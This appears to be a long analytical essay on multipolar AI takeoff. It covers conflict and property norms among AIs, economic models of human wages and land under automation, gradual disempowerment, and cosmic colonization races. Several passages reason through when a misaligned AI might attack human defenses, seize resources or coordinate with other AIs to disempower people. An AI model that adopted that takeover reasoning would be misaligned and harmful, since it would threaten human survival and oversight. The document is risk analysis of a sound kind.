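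A treaty would be harder to enforce for AI than for nuclear weapons. Shulman and Armstrong point out that nuclear weapons need rare materials and large, recognizable equipment, while AI research needs only skilled people and computers. A country that secretly started an intelligence explosion might also become strong enough to ignore any later punishment. But they thought countries would have more to gain from an AI treaty, since an AI accident or one country's monopoly could threaten everyone. They also thought early AI systems might help enforce it.

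*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* suggests two ways to make promises more believable. Better lie detection could reveal whether leaders intend to keep a treaty. Developers could also train an AI to refuse to help its own country overpower others, though rivals would need to inspect that training and be sure nobody could undo it. Omohundro imagined something similar among AIs in *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), where a criminal AI might agree to have respect for the law written into its goals to avoid imprisonment.

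### Coalitions and fights among the weak

Several slower systems may be stronger together than the leader. Suppose the leader has 40% of all military power and three rivals have 20% each. Together the rivals have 60%, enough to stop it. But if the leader attacks one of them and the others stay out, it can take that rival's share and end up with 60%, leaving the other two too weak to stop it even together. The others therefore have to defend the first victim, even if the leader promises to leave them alone. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes extending the threat of sabotage in this way, so that several countries share it.

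Wu expects such opposition to make domination difficult. The slower systems only have to block the leader, which usually takes less time than overpowering everyone else. They might catch up if the leader hits a bottleneck, or develop in secret so that it doesn't know whom to attack. The leader also has to keep its lead long enough to use it. These arguments show that a multipolar outcome is possible, which was Wu's aim, but not how likely it is, and most of the arguments would fail if takeoff were fast enough.

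The leader can recruit allies too. A few hundred Spaniards under Hernán Cortés brought down the Aztec Empire with the help of many thousands of local people who wanted to be rid of it. Spain then ruled its former allies. Slower AIs might likewise help a leader defeat a neighbor they want gone, and the leader might then attack or absorb them.

AIs that each wanted the whole world for themselves would find it especially hard to cooperate. Fearon compares a similar situation to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight, but would like most of all to shoot the other in the back. In his model, no peaceful arrangement is stable if striking first raises a side's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined losses from war, measured as a share of the prize. For example, if the attacker wins 80% of the time and war loses each side a tenth of the prize's value, striking first instead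 of second raises a side's chance of winning from 20% to 80%. That gain of 60 percentage points exceeds the combined losses of 20%, so peace is unstable. Weapons that give an advantage to whoever strikes first, such as some cyberattacks, would therefore make alliances between AIs fragile.

The weakest AIs might attack earliest. Suppose there are ten AIs, and one of them has a 1% chance of overpowering human defenses. If it succeeds, it must then fight the other nine, and each of the ten is equally likely to win, so its overall chance is 0.1%. If its chance of overpowering humans rises by 50% a year while the number of AIs doubles every year, its overall chance falls to about 0.04% after three years. A slow-improving AI that wants everything should therefore attack now, while a fast-improving one would do better to wait. An AI also faces competition from its own developer's next model, which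 may have slightly different goals and will probably replace it.

Fights between AIs could give people warning, because an early attack would probably fail and AIs might report each other to win people's trust. But the argument assumes that the AIs want everything. An AI content with a small, safe share has no reason to risk it for a 0.1% chance of victory, and it could form more lasting alliances.

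### Property rules among AIs

Developers replace their models often, and a new AI may overtake the current leader and leave it among the slower systems. An AI that expects this has a reason to support rules that protect the property of the weak, much as young workers, who will retire one day, have a reason not to confiscate the savings of retired people.

Suppose the leader owns 50% of all resources and a slow rival owns 1%. The leader thinks there is a 30% chance that a newer AI will overtake it. If it robs the slow rival, it gains one percentage point but sets an example that makes the newer AI, if it overtakes the leader, 10 percentage points more likely to take everything the leader has. The expected loss is 0.3 × 0.1 × 50 = 1.5 percentage points, which is more than the gain, so the leader should leave the rival alone. If the chance of being overtaken is only 5%, the expected loss is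 0.25 percentage points, and the leader gains more than it loses by robbing the rival.

In a passage that Dai quotes, Hanson applied the idea to people by comparing living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retired people have few skills to offer, so they mostly need their neighbors to respect their property. He hoped the robots would keep the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected people, since breaking those laws would then endanger the robots too.

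Dai thinks mergers would undermine this hope. AIs that combined their goals would no longer need laws to settle disputes with one another, so they would have no reason to keep laws that happened to protect slower systems. The leader could also apply different rules to different groups. Colonial powers enforced property rights among their own citizens while taking land from other people, without making property at home much less secure. Slow systems are safest when the strong cannot easily exclude them from legal protection, for instance because both hold shares in the same companies and use the same courts.

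### How the choice could change during a takeoff

A leader might treat its rivals differently as circumstances change.

| Choice | Conditions that favor it |
|---|---|
| Attack | Rivals cannot retaliate or unite; the leader can use their hardware fully; few unclaimed resources remain |
| Absorb | Large organizations of AIs run smoothly; rivals will sell, or both sides can check a joint successor's goals |
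| Leave alone | Growth is easier than conquest; rivals can retaliate or unite; the leader may later be overtaken |

Early in a takeoff, factories are still adding chips and nuclear weapons still work, so a leader would usually lose less by leaving rivals alone or buying them than by attacking. The greatest danger then is probably a preventive strike by the slower side. Later, the leader may have claimed most of the new resources, found defenses against its rivals' weapons and stopped worrying about newcomers. Slower systems would then be easiest to attack, and their resources would have become worth taking. Years of peaceful treatment would therefore be weak evidence that the slower systems were safe, unless an agreement made while they were strong still bound the leader.

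## Could humans live on among much faster-growing AIs?

Humans would probably be the slowest growers of all. The world's population grows by less than 1% a year. An AI short of resources can move to cheaper chips or run more slowly, but people can't redesign their need for food, water, shelter and a tolerable climate.

Those needs are small when measured in energy. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky puts the power use of a human body at 100 watts, which comes to 800 gigawatts for eight billion people. But crops store only a tiny part of the sunlight that falls on them, so feeding people takes a lot of land.

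People could also lose a habitable climate without losing any land. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a future in which fusion power stations release so much waste heat that the Earth warms by about 25°C. The planet's temperature rises with the fourth root of the energy it has to shed, so that much warming takes waste heat equal to about 45% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Humanity now uses roughly 20 terawatts, thousands of times less. An AI economy that doubled its energy use every year would reach that level in under 12 years.

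### Why the weaker party can gain from trade

Under the law of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. This is economists' standard reason for expecting the weak to be useful to the strong. Suppose a person and an AI-controlled robot can each cook meals or write reports.

| | Meals per hour | Reports per hour | Reports given up per meal |
|---|---|---|---|
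| Person | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Robot | 10 | 100 | 10 |

The robot does both jobs better, but it gives up ten reports for every meal it cooks, while the person gives up only one. Suppose they trade at five reports per meal. Working alone for eight hours, the person could produce three meals and five reports. If the person instead cooks eight meals and trades five of them, they end the day with three meals and 25 reports. The robot gains too, because it gives 25 reports for the five meals, and cooking them itself would have meant producing 50 fewer reports.

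This result is sound, but it doesn't guarantee that the weaker party can earn a living. If a machine can do a day's human work for $1 of electricity and wear, no employer needs to pay a person more than $1 a day for that job. Both sides still gain from the exchange, but someone who needs $5 a day for food and rent can't survive on that wage. The economist Anton Korinek made this point in AEI's *5 quick questions for economist Anton Korinek on AI*, when the interviewer asked whether comparative advantage would protect human workers.

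The law also assumes that both parties keep what they started with. Yudkowsky observes that it never implied that Europeans would get richer by trading with Native Americans than by taking their land. The land could be worth more to the Europeans than anything its owners had to sell.

### When land earns more from AI than from food

A high enough rent can dispossess people without violence. Solar panels on a hectare that could feed five people might supply an average of 50 kilowatts, a hundred times the power those five people's bodies use. That comes to about 438,000 kilowatt-hours a year. The table shows how much rent an AI company could offer for the land, depending on how much it would pay per kilowatt-hour on top of the cost of the panels. The last column shows how much of a $3,000 annual wage each of the five people would have left after paying a fifth of that rent.

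| Offer per kilowatt-hour | Rent for the hectare | Rent per person | Left from the wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | $4,380 | $876 | $2,124 |
| $0.03 | $13,140 | $2,628 | $372 |
| $0.05 | $21,900 | $4,380 | −$1,380 |

At five cents, the owner earns more by switching from crops to panels, even though the workers are as productive as before and nobody has broken a law. The offer would tend to rise as AIs learned to earn more from each unit of electricity. Wages might fall as well, since the AIs would also be getting better at the workers' jobs.

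*The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)* (Korinek, 2019) describes a similar case, in which horses and people were two populations that lived in symbiosis for centuries, until tractors made horses useless on farms and their numbers in the United States collapsed. Horses could still pull plows, but their work no longer covered the cost of their hay.

### Korinek's model of humans and machines

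In his talk, Korinek treats people and machines alike, whereas economists normally treat people as consumers and machines as things people use. Both absorb resources to maintain themselves and multiply, supply labor, and depend on a fixed supply of something like land or energy. By his rough accounting, human consumption made up 68% of American spending in 2018, and investment in machines made up 18%. He thinks the second figure is much too low, because national accounts leave out most of what companies spend on keeping their machines and software running.

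Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, gives a simple version of the model:

Y = T^α · (A_h·L_h + A_m·L_m)^(1−α)

Y is total output and T is the fixed supply of land and energy. L_h and L_m are the numbers of humans and machines, A_h and A_m are their productivities, and α is the share of output that goes to the owners of T. Each human and each machine needs a certain amount of output to keep going. A population grows when its members get more than that and shrinks when they get less.

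In this example, T = 1, α = 1/2 and A_h = 1, and every human and every machine needs 1 unit of output. The table shows the size at which the human population settles if people own all the land and machines.

| Machine productivity | Human population | Wage, as a share of what a person needs | Share of human income that comes from land |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machines | 1.0 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 1.3 | 25% | 75% |
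| 10 | 2.8 | 10% | 90% |

Better machines allow more people to live, even though wages fall, because the machines raise the rent that people collect on their land. If the population stayed at 1 instead of growing, the best machines in the table would give each person 2.6 times what they need. But anyone who owned no land would earn a tenth of what it takes to survive.

If the machines own the land, they multiply until they use all the output. With a machine productivity of 10, human wages then fall to a twentieth of what a person needs, and the human population dies out. The economy continues without human customers and produces twice as much as it did when people owned everything.

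Korinek proves a more general result that he calls the "Iron Law of Population". If machine productivity keeps growing, human wages and human numbers both go to zero unless at least one of three things is true:

- People keep all the property, so that AIs own nothing.
- AIs have no use for any of the scarce resources that people need.
- AIs can't do without some product that only human labor can supply.

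Full automation would rule out the last of these. AIs that moved to space might eventually leave farmland alone, but early in a takeoff they would be competing for land and power on Earth. That leaves ownership as the main protection. The result concerns the long run and doesn't establish whether the decline would take decades or millennia. It also assumes that human population rises and falls with income, which hasn't been true of rich countries for a long time.

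### What happens to wages on the way

Over the past two and a half centuries, living standards in advanced countries have risen about twentyfold. In the lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek attributes this to the scarcity of human labor, because factories could build more machines but not more workers. AI would end that scarcity, since new data centers would add AI workers.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model human work as many small tasks, ranked by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Machines take over the tasks that need the least computing first, then move up the ranking. At first wages rise, because workers doing the remaining tasks have more and better machines to work with. Past a certain threshold, so many workers have lost their old tasks that labor is no longer scarce, and a person can earn only what a machine would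 earn in the same job. If that machine costs $10,000 and rents for 10% of its price per year, the worker earns $1,000 a year.

| Scenario | When machines can do every task | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Never | Rise indefinitely |
| Baseline AGI | In 20 years | Collapse as full automation approaches |
| Aggressive AGI | In 5 years | Collapse sooner |
| Burst of automation, then a long tail of hard tasks | Never | Collapse, then recover as investment catches up |

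Output grows about ten times faster in the AGI scenarios than under business as usual. The household in the model both owns the machines and does the work, so its total income can rise even as its wages collapse. Whether the same would happen to real households depends on how much they own.

Korinek and Suh found that a fixed supply of minerals or other resources lowers wages and can stop growth. Automated invention raises wages because it increases the return on everything, including labor. Society could also reserve some jobs, such as priest and judge, for people. With enough of these "nostalgic jobs", wages could keep growing even after machines could do everything. This protection depends on customers continuing to insist on a human or laws continuing to require one. A country that dropped such a law might grow faster than one that kept it.

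Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, reviewed many models and also concluded that advanced AI would probably reduce labor's share of income, perhaps to zero. A smaller share of a much larger economy could still mean higher wages, so this finding doesn't imply that wages will collapse.

### Living on property

People who own land, machines or shares in AI companies could become very rich while wages fall. Their share of total wealth might still shrink, especially if AIs own property and reinvest more of what they earn than people do.

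In the next table, people start with 99 of the world's 100 units of wealth. Human wealth grows 20% a year and AI wealth grows 50%. The land that feeds everyone initially costs 2 units, and its price rises in line with total wealth.

| Year | Human wealth | Human share of wealth | Price of the land that feeds everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 99% | 2 |
| 20 | 3,800 | 53% | 142 |
| 30 | 23,500 | 11% | 4,300 |
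| 40 | 145,500 | 1.3% | 224,000 |

After 40 years, people are almost 1,500 times as rich as they were, yet even together they can't afford the land that grows their food. Their money buys nearly unlimited amounts of anything AIs can manufacture, but less and less of anything in fixed supply. A shrinking share of wealth is harmless only as long as people aren't bidding against AIs for something they need.

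People who already owned farmland could keep it if they refused enormous offers, though a tax based on the land's market value could force them to sell. Cheap synthetic food would also help by reducing the amount of land people need.

The larger difficulty is that most people own very little. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that capital and land are already distributed much more unevenly than income, and that people would find it increasingly hard to make up the difference through work. Someone without property would depend on relatives, charity or the government.

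*Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018) lists some policies that could help. A government could pay everyone enough to live on, reserve some property for humans, or steer research toward technology that complements people. Reserving land deals most directly with the problem in the table, because people would not have to outbid anyone for it, whereas a cash income would have to rise as fast as the price of land.

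### Would AIs respect human property?

All of this assumes that AIs continue to honor human claims after they become far more capable than the people who hold them. Barnett expects that they mostly would (*Matthew Barnett's Shortform*). He reasons that if parents used genetic engineering to have much more intelligent children, those children would surpass ordinary people but would probably work within existing institutions instead of overthrowing the government. AIs may also want secure property for themselves, and they would risk losses by robbing people who could fight back.

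The comparison with engineered children is reassuring partly because those children would grow up in human families and need the same food and climate as everyone else. AIs would share fewer of those needs, and their owners could copy them in large numbers.

Even strictly enforced property rights might not protect people from bad bargains. A commenter on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, the LessWrong copy of Yudkowsky's essay, asks whether we could run a society that respected the property rights of dogs. Nobody could confirm that a dog had understood a contract, so the humans trading with it would soon own everything. People might keep their property longer if they had AI advisers that were loyal to them and nearly as capable as the AIs on the other side.

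Rivalry between AIs might not protect humans either. In a discussion under a post by Nate Soares of MIRI, one participant argued that competing AIs would very likely coordinate to disempower humans, as colonial powers did while constantly fighting one another. Another saw no clear reason why AIs would find it easier to coordinate with each other than with people. People's property, like that of other slow-growing systems, would be safer if powerful AIs held shares in the same companies.

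### Gradual disempowerment

Courts, police and governments enforce property rights, and so far these institutions have needed people. Workers pay most of the taxes, soldiers can refuse orders, and companies need customers and staff. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could remove this dependence step by step. Each decision to replace people with AI might be sensible by itself, but together they would leave an economy, a culture and a state with little reason left to serve human interests. This could happen without a hostile AI or any single great advance in technology.

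A government could lose its financial incentive to protect wages if most of its tax revenue came from AI companies. Suppose wages supply $60 of every $100 it collects and AI companies supply $10. A policy that raised AI profits by 10% and cut wages by 10% would cost the government $5. If AI companies later supplied $60 and wages only $10, the same policy would bring in an extra $5. Rejecting the policy would then cost the government money, even if officials cared about workers as much as before.

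*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, proposes corporations run by AIs. In response to the objection that this would disempower humans, it argues that humans could still elect representatives and regulate AI, and that the corporations would have human owners. It seems better for the money from automation to go to human shareholders than to AIs that nobody owns. But votes matter only if somebody carries out the result. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that even dictators currently rely on supporters who can desert them. An automated army and civil service would remove that check.

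*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume AI will progress without interruption while human institutions decline. The objection is fair because AI companies need power grids, courts and customers, and a serious social breakdown could interrupt their work. The objection is weaker if AI keeps those services running well for the companies while people lose their say in them.

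Another 2026 paper, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, sets a higher bar for calling the result permanent, requiring that people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of getting it back. People often delegate decisions, for example to doctors and pilots, but can still replace them. By this standard, a government that lets AI write its budgets hasn't disempowered anyone as long as a new government could end the practice. That might change once no human official knew how to write a budget, even if ministers still signed each one.

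Some follow-up work looks for early signs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies how people use AI assistants today, and doesn't treat deferring to an assistant as harmful in itself. It suggests that people will have to compete with teams of humans and AIs before they compete with AIs acting alone. If such teams win by letting the AI's judgment replace their human members' values, important work could drift away from what people want while humans still appear to be doing it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds short-sighted policymaking as a cause. So far the case rests mainly on reasoning about incentives, and no country has yet automated enough of its economy to test it.

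### Would a superintelligence spare Earth a little sunlight?

Some optimists argue that humans would survive even without legal protection or kindness from AIs, because the solar system is so large that superintelligent AIs would not need the Earth. Yudkowsky wrote his 2024 essay to refute this. An AI that wanted as much energy as possible might surround the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap so that sunlight still reached the Earth would reduce the AI's energy by a fraction of about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The same fraction of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, a French businessman, is about $77. Yudkowsky argues that an AI would not give up the sunlight merely because the loss is small, just as Arnault would not give a stranger $77 merely because he can afford to.

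People could not easily buy the sunlight either. They would have to use it to make something worth more to the AI than what the AI could make with it. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could do that.

The argument requires at least one AI that keeps seeking more resources. Yudkowsky expects companies to build such AIs because they are more useful. If OpenAI built an AI that went off to the woods with one small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. Soares argues that an AI would also have a reason to act against people because they could build a second superintelligence, which might threaten the first.

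Several replies on LessWrong criticize the comparison with Arnault. One commenter estimated that he has given about 0.1% of his wealth to charity, around two million times the fraction the Earth would need. Another thought a pension was a better analogy. If Arnault seized your company, which earned $77 a year, and built it into one earning $170 billion, he would probably agree if you asked for $77 a year so as not to starve. People set aside national parks for much the same reason.

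Yudkowsky's defenders answer that a slightly generous AI could direct its generosity at many things besides humans. If it felt some obligation to its predecessors, for example, it might have thousands of earlier AIs to consider as well as humans. But unlike most other possible causes, humans already exist, so the AI can't avoid deciding what happens to them.

The most important reply to Yudkowsky is that his conclusion holds for completely indifferent AIs, but AIs may not be completely indifferent. Christiano and Shulman both think a superintelligence might care about people very slightly, which could be enough for people to survive. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and mean giving up well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. It puts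 the chance that AIs would have at least this much motivation at about 85%, and the chance that such a small motivation wouldn't be enough at about 20%.

Redwood Research guesses that if misaligned AIs seized nearly all power, about half of humanity would die, with a 25% chance of extinction. These rough figures include deaths from the takeover itself and from AIs that actively want to kill people. A reader who found the reasoning sensible still put the chance that AIs would care about people even a little at no more than 10 to 15%. Replacing the original estimate of 85% with the reader's lowers the chance that slight caring exists and is enough from about 70% to about 10%.

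Competition between AIs could keep even an AI that cares about people from protecting them. An AI with no rivals loses almost nothing in the long run by waiting a month to protect people. But if several AIs are racing and each doubles its resources every month, one that waits a month ends up half the size of the others. Redwood Research lists this kind of race among the cases where a small motivation to protect people would fail, unless the AIs could all agree to wait.

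An AI that cares a little about humans might also care about the wrong thing. It could keep people alive in shelters while it boiled the oceans, or preserve something it considered human but we would not.

### How the outcome depends on the AIs

People's prospects differ greatly depending on what the fast-growing AIs care about and whether they obey the law.

| The AIs | What keeps people alive | The main danger |
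|---|---|---|
| Aligned with people | The AIs provide for them | The AIs may serve only some people |
| Indifferent, but law-abiding | Property, public payments or reserved land | AIs outbid people, or the law changes |
| Indifferent and lawless | Any remaining ability to resist | AIs take the land or ruin the climate |

Faster growth would be good for humans if the AIs were aligned. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a future with enough wealth to give everyone a life that today's billionaires would envy, and this could take a negligible share of all resources. But an AI could be aligned only in the narrower sense that it faithfully serves its owner. People with no property would then depend on the owners' generosity, or on a government strong enough to tax the owners.

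AIs that obeyed the law but were indifferent to people could leave them rich or extinct, and the outcome might depend on who owned the farmland and how the law treated waste heat. In the land-price example, people lose access to food through legal sales after 40 years of extraordinary prosperity. They would have had decades to prevent this, though their political influence might have been shrinking over that time.

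Redwood Research agrees with Yudkowsky that everyone would die if lawless AIs had complete power and no concern at all for people. Before any AI has that much power, people can still shut down data centers, withhold supplies or side with one AI against another. A law that kept farmland under human control would protect people from indifferent AIs only as long as somebody could enforce it.

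## Can a slow or cautious AI keep its place in the long run?

An AI or the company directing it may choose to grow slowly, whereas people have no alternative. A developer may stop to test a model for safety, and a government may want to deliberate before it commits resources it can't get back. An AI may also use resources on what it values instead of on growth. When growth is exponential and the supply of resources is fixed, any lasting difference in growth rates eventually eliminates the slower side, although sub-exponential growth can protect it. A cautious system's prospects therefore depend on how much its caution slows its growth, and for how long.

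### Copying the rival's strategy

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Christiano asked whether people could keep their share of the future by doing whatever their rivals do. Suppose AIs that don't share human goals control 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor had argued that people could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AIs. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AIs do, each should end up with about as much influence as the AIs, so people together would keep their 99%.

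This works only if the strategy-stealing assumption holds, which says that for any strategy the AIs could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has a matching one. "Stealing" here means imitating. If the AIs make money by designing chips, people can have their own AI design chips and keep the profit. Christiano specified that the strategy must bring "flexible" influence, which people can use later for whatever they decide they want. A group could then take its time deciding on its goals without falling behind in resources.

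Small groups can't always copy the plans of larger ones. A company with 1% of the world's chips can't carry out a plan that needs 30%, though a company with 30% can imitate the smaller one, if necessary by splitting into smaller units.

Christiano described several ways the assumption could fail, and thought the most important was that aligning AI may be difficult. If people can build capable AIs but can't make those AIs serve them, owning 99% of the chips won't help. People are also physically fragile, so an AI that doesn't need breathable air can threaten to ruin the atmosphere, and people can't make the same threat in return. People may be easier to manipulate than AIs, and a reckless AI may take risks that a careful group would refuse.

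Some goals are also harder to pursue quickly. An AI that wants as many copies as possible of some simple object knows from the start which resources it needs. People don't yet agree on what they want in the long run, so they may have to choose which resources to acquire before they have worked that out. Dai objected that acting early may matter, in which case people could keep their share of influence and still miss much of what they would have wanted.

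Dai also saw a conflict between obedience and competitiveness. If an owner tells an AI to put all its money into a bad business, an AI that obeys will fall behind one that pursues its own goals without interference. Christiano answered that the owner could give a broader instruction, such as to make money and keep the owner in control of it. Dai replied that Christiano's earlier writing on safe AI had described much narrower tasks, such as scheduling an appointment. This objection seems serious, because an AI that can be trusted only with narrow tasks probably can't match a rival's long-term planning.

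### Growing first and spending later

A system whose values take a lot of resources to satisfy can give up less growth by waiting to satisfy them. Suppose three systems each start with 100 units of resources. At the start of every year, each uses some of its resources to satisfy its values, and whatever is left doubles by the end of the year.

| Yearly spending | Total spent in ten years | Resources after ten years |
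|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 102,400 |
| 1 unit | 10 | 100,354 |
| 10% of resources | 4,451 | 35,705 |

The system that spends 10% a year ends with about a third as much as the one that waits. The system that waits gives up 4,451 units of early spending and gains about 66,700 units to spend later. If both systems value early and later spending equally, waiting is much better.

Some values require using resources now, because people who starve this year gain nothing from resources available in ten years. But keeping a fixed number of people alive takes a fixed amount each year, like the 1 unit a year in the table, which reduces the system's final resources by only 2%. The same applies to safety. As a company grows, a security team of constant size comes to use a negligible share of its resources, whereas the loss from a rule that takes a tenth of those resources every year keeps compounding.

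### Saving and learning in markets

In the 1950s the economists Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman conjectured that competition moves wealth toward people with realistic expectations. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) illustrates how this could work with investors who bet repeatedly on an uncertain event.

Suppose A thinks there is a 70% chance of rain each year and B thinks it is 50%. Each splits a 50-unit bet in proportion to these beliefs, so A bets 35 on rain and B bets 25. If it rains, those who bet on rain share the whole pot in proportion to their bets. A gets 35/60 of it, or 58%, and B gets 42%.

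Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in light of evidence, gives the same numbers. Someone who starts out equally unsure whether the chance of rain is 70% or 50% should, after one rainy year, put 58% on the first hypothesis. In general,

new share of i = (old share of i × pᵢ) / (sum of the same product over all investors)

where pᵢ is the probability that investor i gave to what happened. If we read "share" as "degree of belief in hypothesis i", this is Bayes' rule. Wealth moves from one investor to another just as belief moves from one hypothesis to another.

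Investors also differ in how much they save. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved that when markets are complete, long-run survival depends only on patience and beliefs. Complete markets are ones in which people can bet on, or insure against, every possible event. When one year's outcome doesn't affect the next, each investor has a survival index:

sᵢ = log βᵢ − Σ p·log(p/pᵢ)

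The discount factor βᵢ is how much the investor values consumption next year compared with this year. The sum covers all possible outcomes, where p is the true probability of each and pᵢ is the investor's estimate. This sum is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it is zero if the estimates are right and grows as they get worse. An investor whose index is below another investor's eventually loses its entire share.

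In this example the true chance of rain is 70%.

| Investor | β | Estimated chance of rain | log β | Divergence | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient, accurate | 0.95 | 70% | −0.051 | 0 | −0.051 |
| Patient, slightly wrong | 0.99 | 60% | −0.010 | 0.022 | −0.032 |
| Patient, very wrong | 0.99 | 50% | −0.010 | 0.082 | −0.092 |

A patient investor with slightly wrong beliefs, who consumes 1% of its wealth each year, displaces an accurate investor who consumes about 5%. If the two start with equal wealth, the accurate investor's share of the total falls to 1% in about 230 years. QuantEcon's online lecture *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets* works through a case with a much larger difference in beliefs, in which the better-informed investor loses only if its discount factor is less than 81% of its rival's.

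Caution by itself doesn't put an investor at a disadvantage in these markets, because attitudes to risk don't appear in the index. Deliberation may even help an investor by improving its beliefs. An investor that learns slowly can lose surprisingly little wealth. In another of QuantEcon's examples, two investors start with equal wealth, one 30% confident in the true hypothesis and the other 70%. Both eventually learn the truth, and their shares of wealth settle at 30% and 70%.

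An investor that considers more complicated hypotheses can do worse. Blume and Easley found that an investor with more unknown quantities to estimate than its rival eventually disappears, though very slowly, even if both learn the truth. With one additional unknown, its wealth relative to its rival's falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of observations, so it takes about 10,000 observations to fall to a hundredth of its initial value.

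### What breaks the market result

Fast growth can undo the advantage of patience. The survival index assumes that the economy's total resources stay within fixed limits. In the growing economies that Blume and Easley analyze, the index gains another term:

new index = sᵢ + δᵢ·g

Here g is the economy's growth rate, and δᵢ is lower for investors who get less and less out of each additional unit of consumption. Suppose one investor has δ = 0 and another has δ = −2. At 3% growth, the second investor's index is 0.06 lower, which greater patience could offset. At 30% growth, it is 0.6 lower, and the second investor would have to value next year's consumption well above this year's to survive, because it otherwise has little reason to save when it expects to be rich anyway. People often value extra wealth less as they get richer, so a system that saved only as much as people with such preferences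 would could lose its place during a takeoff.

In an incomplete market, an investor with mistaken beliefs can end up richer than a well-informed one. Blume and Easley construct an example with one asset that doubles investors' money each period. One investor knows this, while another believes the asset will triple investors' money and therefore saves more. They start with equal wealth, but after ten periods the well-informed investor has less than 2% of their combined wealth. The well-informed investor would win a bet against the optimist's forecast, but no such bet is available in this market.

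A cautious AI developer could lose ground to a rival even if it judges the risks correctly. Suppose it correctly believes that the rival's methods have a 10% chance each year of causing a catastrophe that destroys the financial system. It can't profit by betting on the catastrophe, because nobody could pay out afterward. In every year without a catastrophe, the rival grows faster and seems to have judged the risk better.

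The result also depends on QuantEcon's assumption that a background procedure forces everyone to deliver what they agreed to. Without that enforcement, a patient investor could lose their savings to a rival able to take them by force.

Finally, all the investors can buy the same assets. If a leading AI company can earn 30% a year from a private technology while everyone else earns 10%, the gap is worth about 0.17 a year on the index. An investor with a discount factor of 0.95 could gain at most 0.05 by becoming perfectly patient, which is too little to close the gap. Shares in the leading company would give that investor the same return as the company, so both slow systems and human owners of capital are much safer if they can invest in their faster rivals.

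### The race into unclaimed space

Markets protect slow systems only where somebody enforces property rights. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) imagined space colonization without that enforcement, with settlers sending "seeds", or small colony ships, from one "oasis", such as a star system, to another. Nobody can easily enforce a claim to an empty oasis against ships traveling at a large fraction of the speed of light, so whoever lands first gets it.

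Settlers may want many different things, but if colonization goes on long enough, those at the frontier will be the ones that moved fastest. In Hanson's model, they end up with almost nothing to spare. Of all the seeds launched from an oasis at the leading edge, only one on average survives to settle a new oasis. If two regularly survived, settlers could use the surplus to launch sooner or send their seeds farther. Those that did so would pull ahead, until competition had used up the surplus.

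Building very durable seeds is also worthwhile. Suppose one plain seed in a trillion survives a journey. If a seed can travel twice as far through the same hazards, its chance of surviving the whole journey is the same as a plain seed's chance of surviving half of it, which is one in a million. Doubling the range again raises the chance to one in a thousand.

Slow settlers might still find plenty of resources. Hanson expected the wave of settlers to leave large regions with unused resources and few inhabitants, because seeds die on the way and settlers skip oases where growth is too slow. A system that accepts slow growth could settle these regions later, and might be able to keep them. Hanson (2008) argued that defending even a moderately developed oasis takes far fewer resources than sending enough seeds to take it over, though destroying an oasis with long-range weapons might be feasible.

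Shulman was less sure that the fast settlers would leave much behind. Those behind the frontier might take apart whole solar systems to send fuel or information forward, even for a tiny increase in speed. But he thought a civilization with other values could keep up with them by expanding as fast as possible and pursuing its values only after reaching the most distant galaxies it could.

A patient AI's ships would need to carry instructions for what to do at the end, which would add very little to their other equipment. Shulman suggested that the extra mass might slow them by one part in a trillion. At that rate, they would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind the fastest settlers over 10 billion light-years. Differences in the spacing of stars would affect their progress much more.

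If space offered new resources without limit, even that penalty would eventually put the patient settlers behind. With a head start of 10 light-years, they would lose the lead after about 10 trillion light-years. But because the universe is expanding, ships can reach only galaxies within a few billion light-years, so the patient settlers would still be ahead when there were no more galaxies to reach.

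Hanson agreed that this could work if the patient civilization controlled a large part of the frontier at the start, but noted that it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Its distant colonies would still have to want to carry out the original plan after billions of years of competition. Shulman pointed out that computers can compare copies and correct errors, which makes accidental changes far rarer than mutations in living things. That protects the stored instructions, but colonies might still decide to interpret them differently.

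Delaying departure for space is much riskier than waiting to enjoy what has already been settled. The essay *For A Deep Reflection* argues that a civilization should plan carefully with the help of superintelligence before it settles space, partly to avoid losing most of the future's value to Darwinian competition. If a civilization had no rivals and could otherwise reach 10 billion light-years in every direction, ten years of planning would reduce the volume it could reach by only about three billionths. But if a rival from the same solar system left ten years earlier at the same speed, the rival would arrive first everywhere. Unless the two had agreed on who owns what, the civilization would have to do its planning on the way.

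### What caution costs in a race to build AI

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of ability and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

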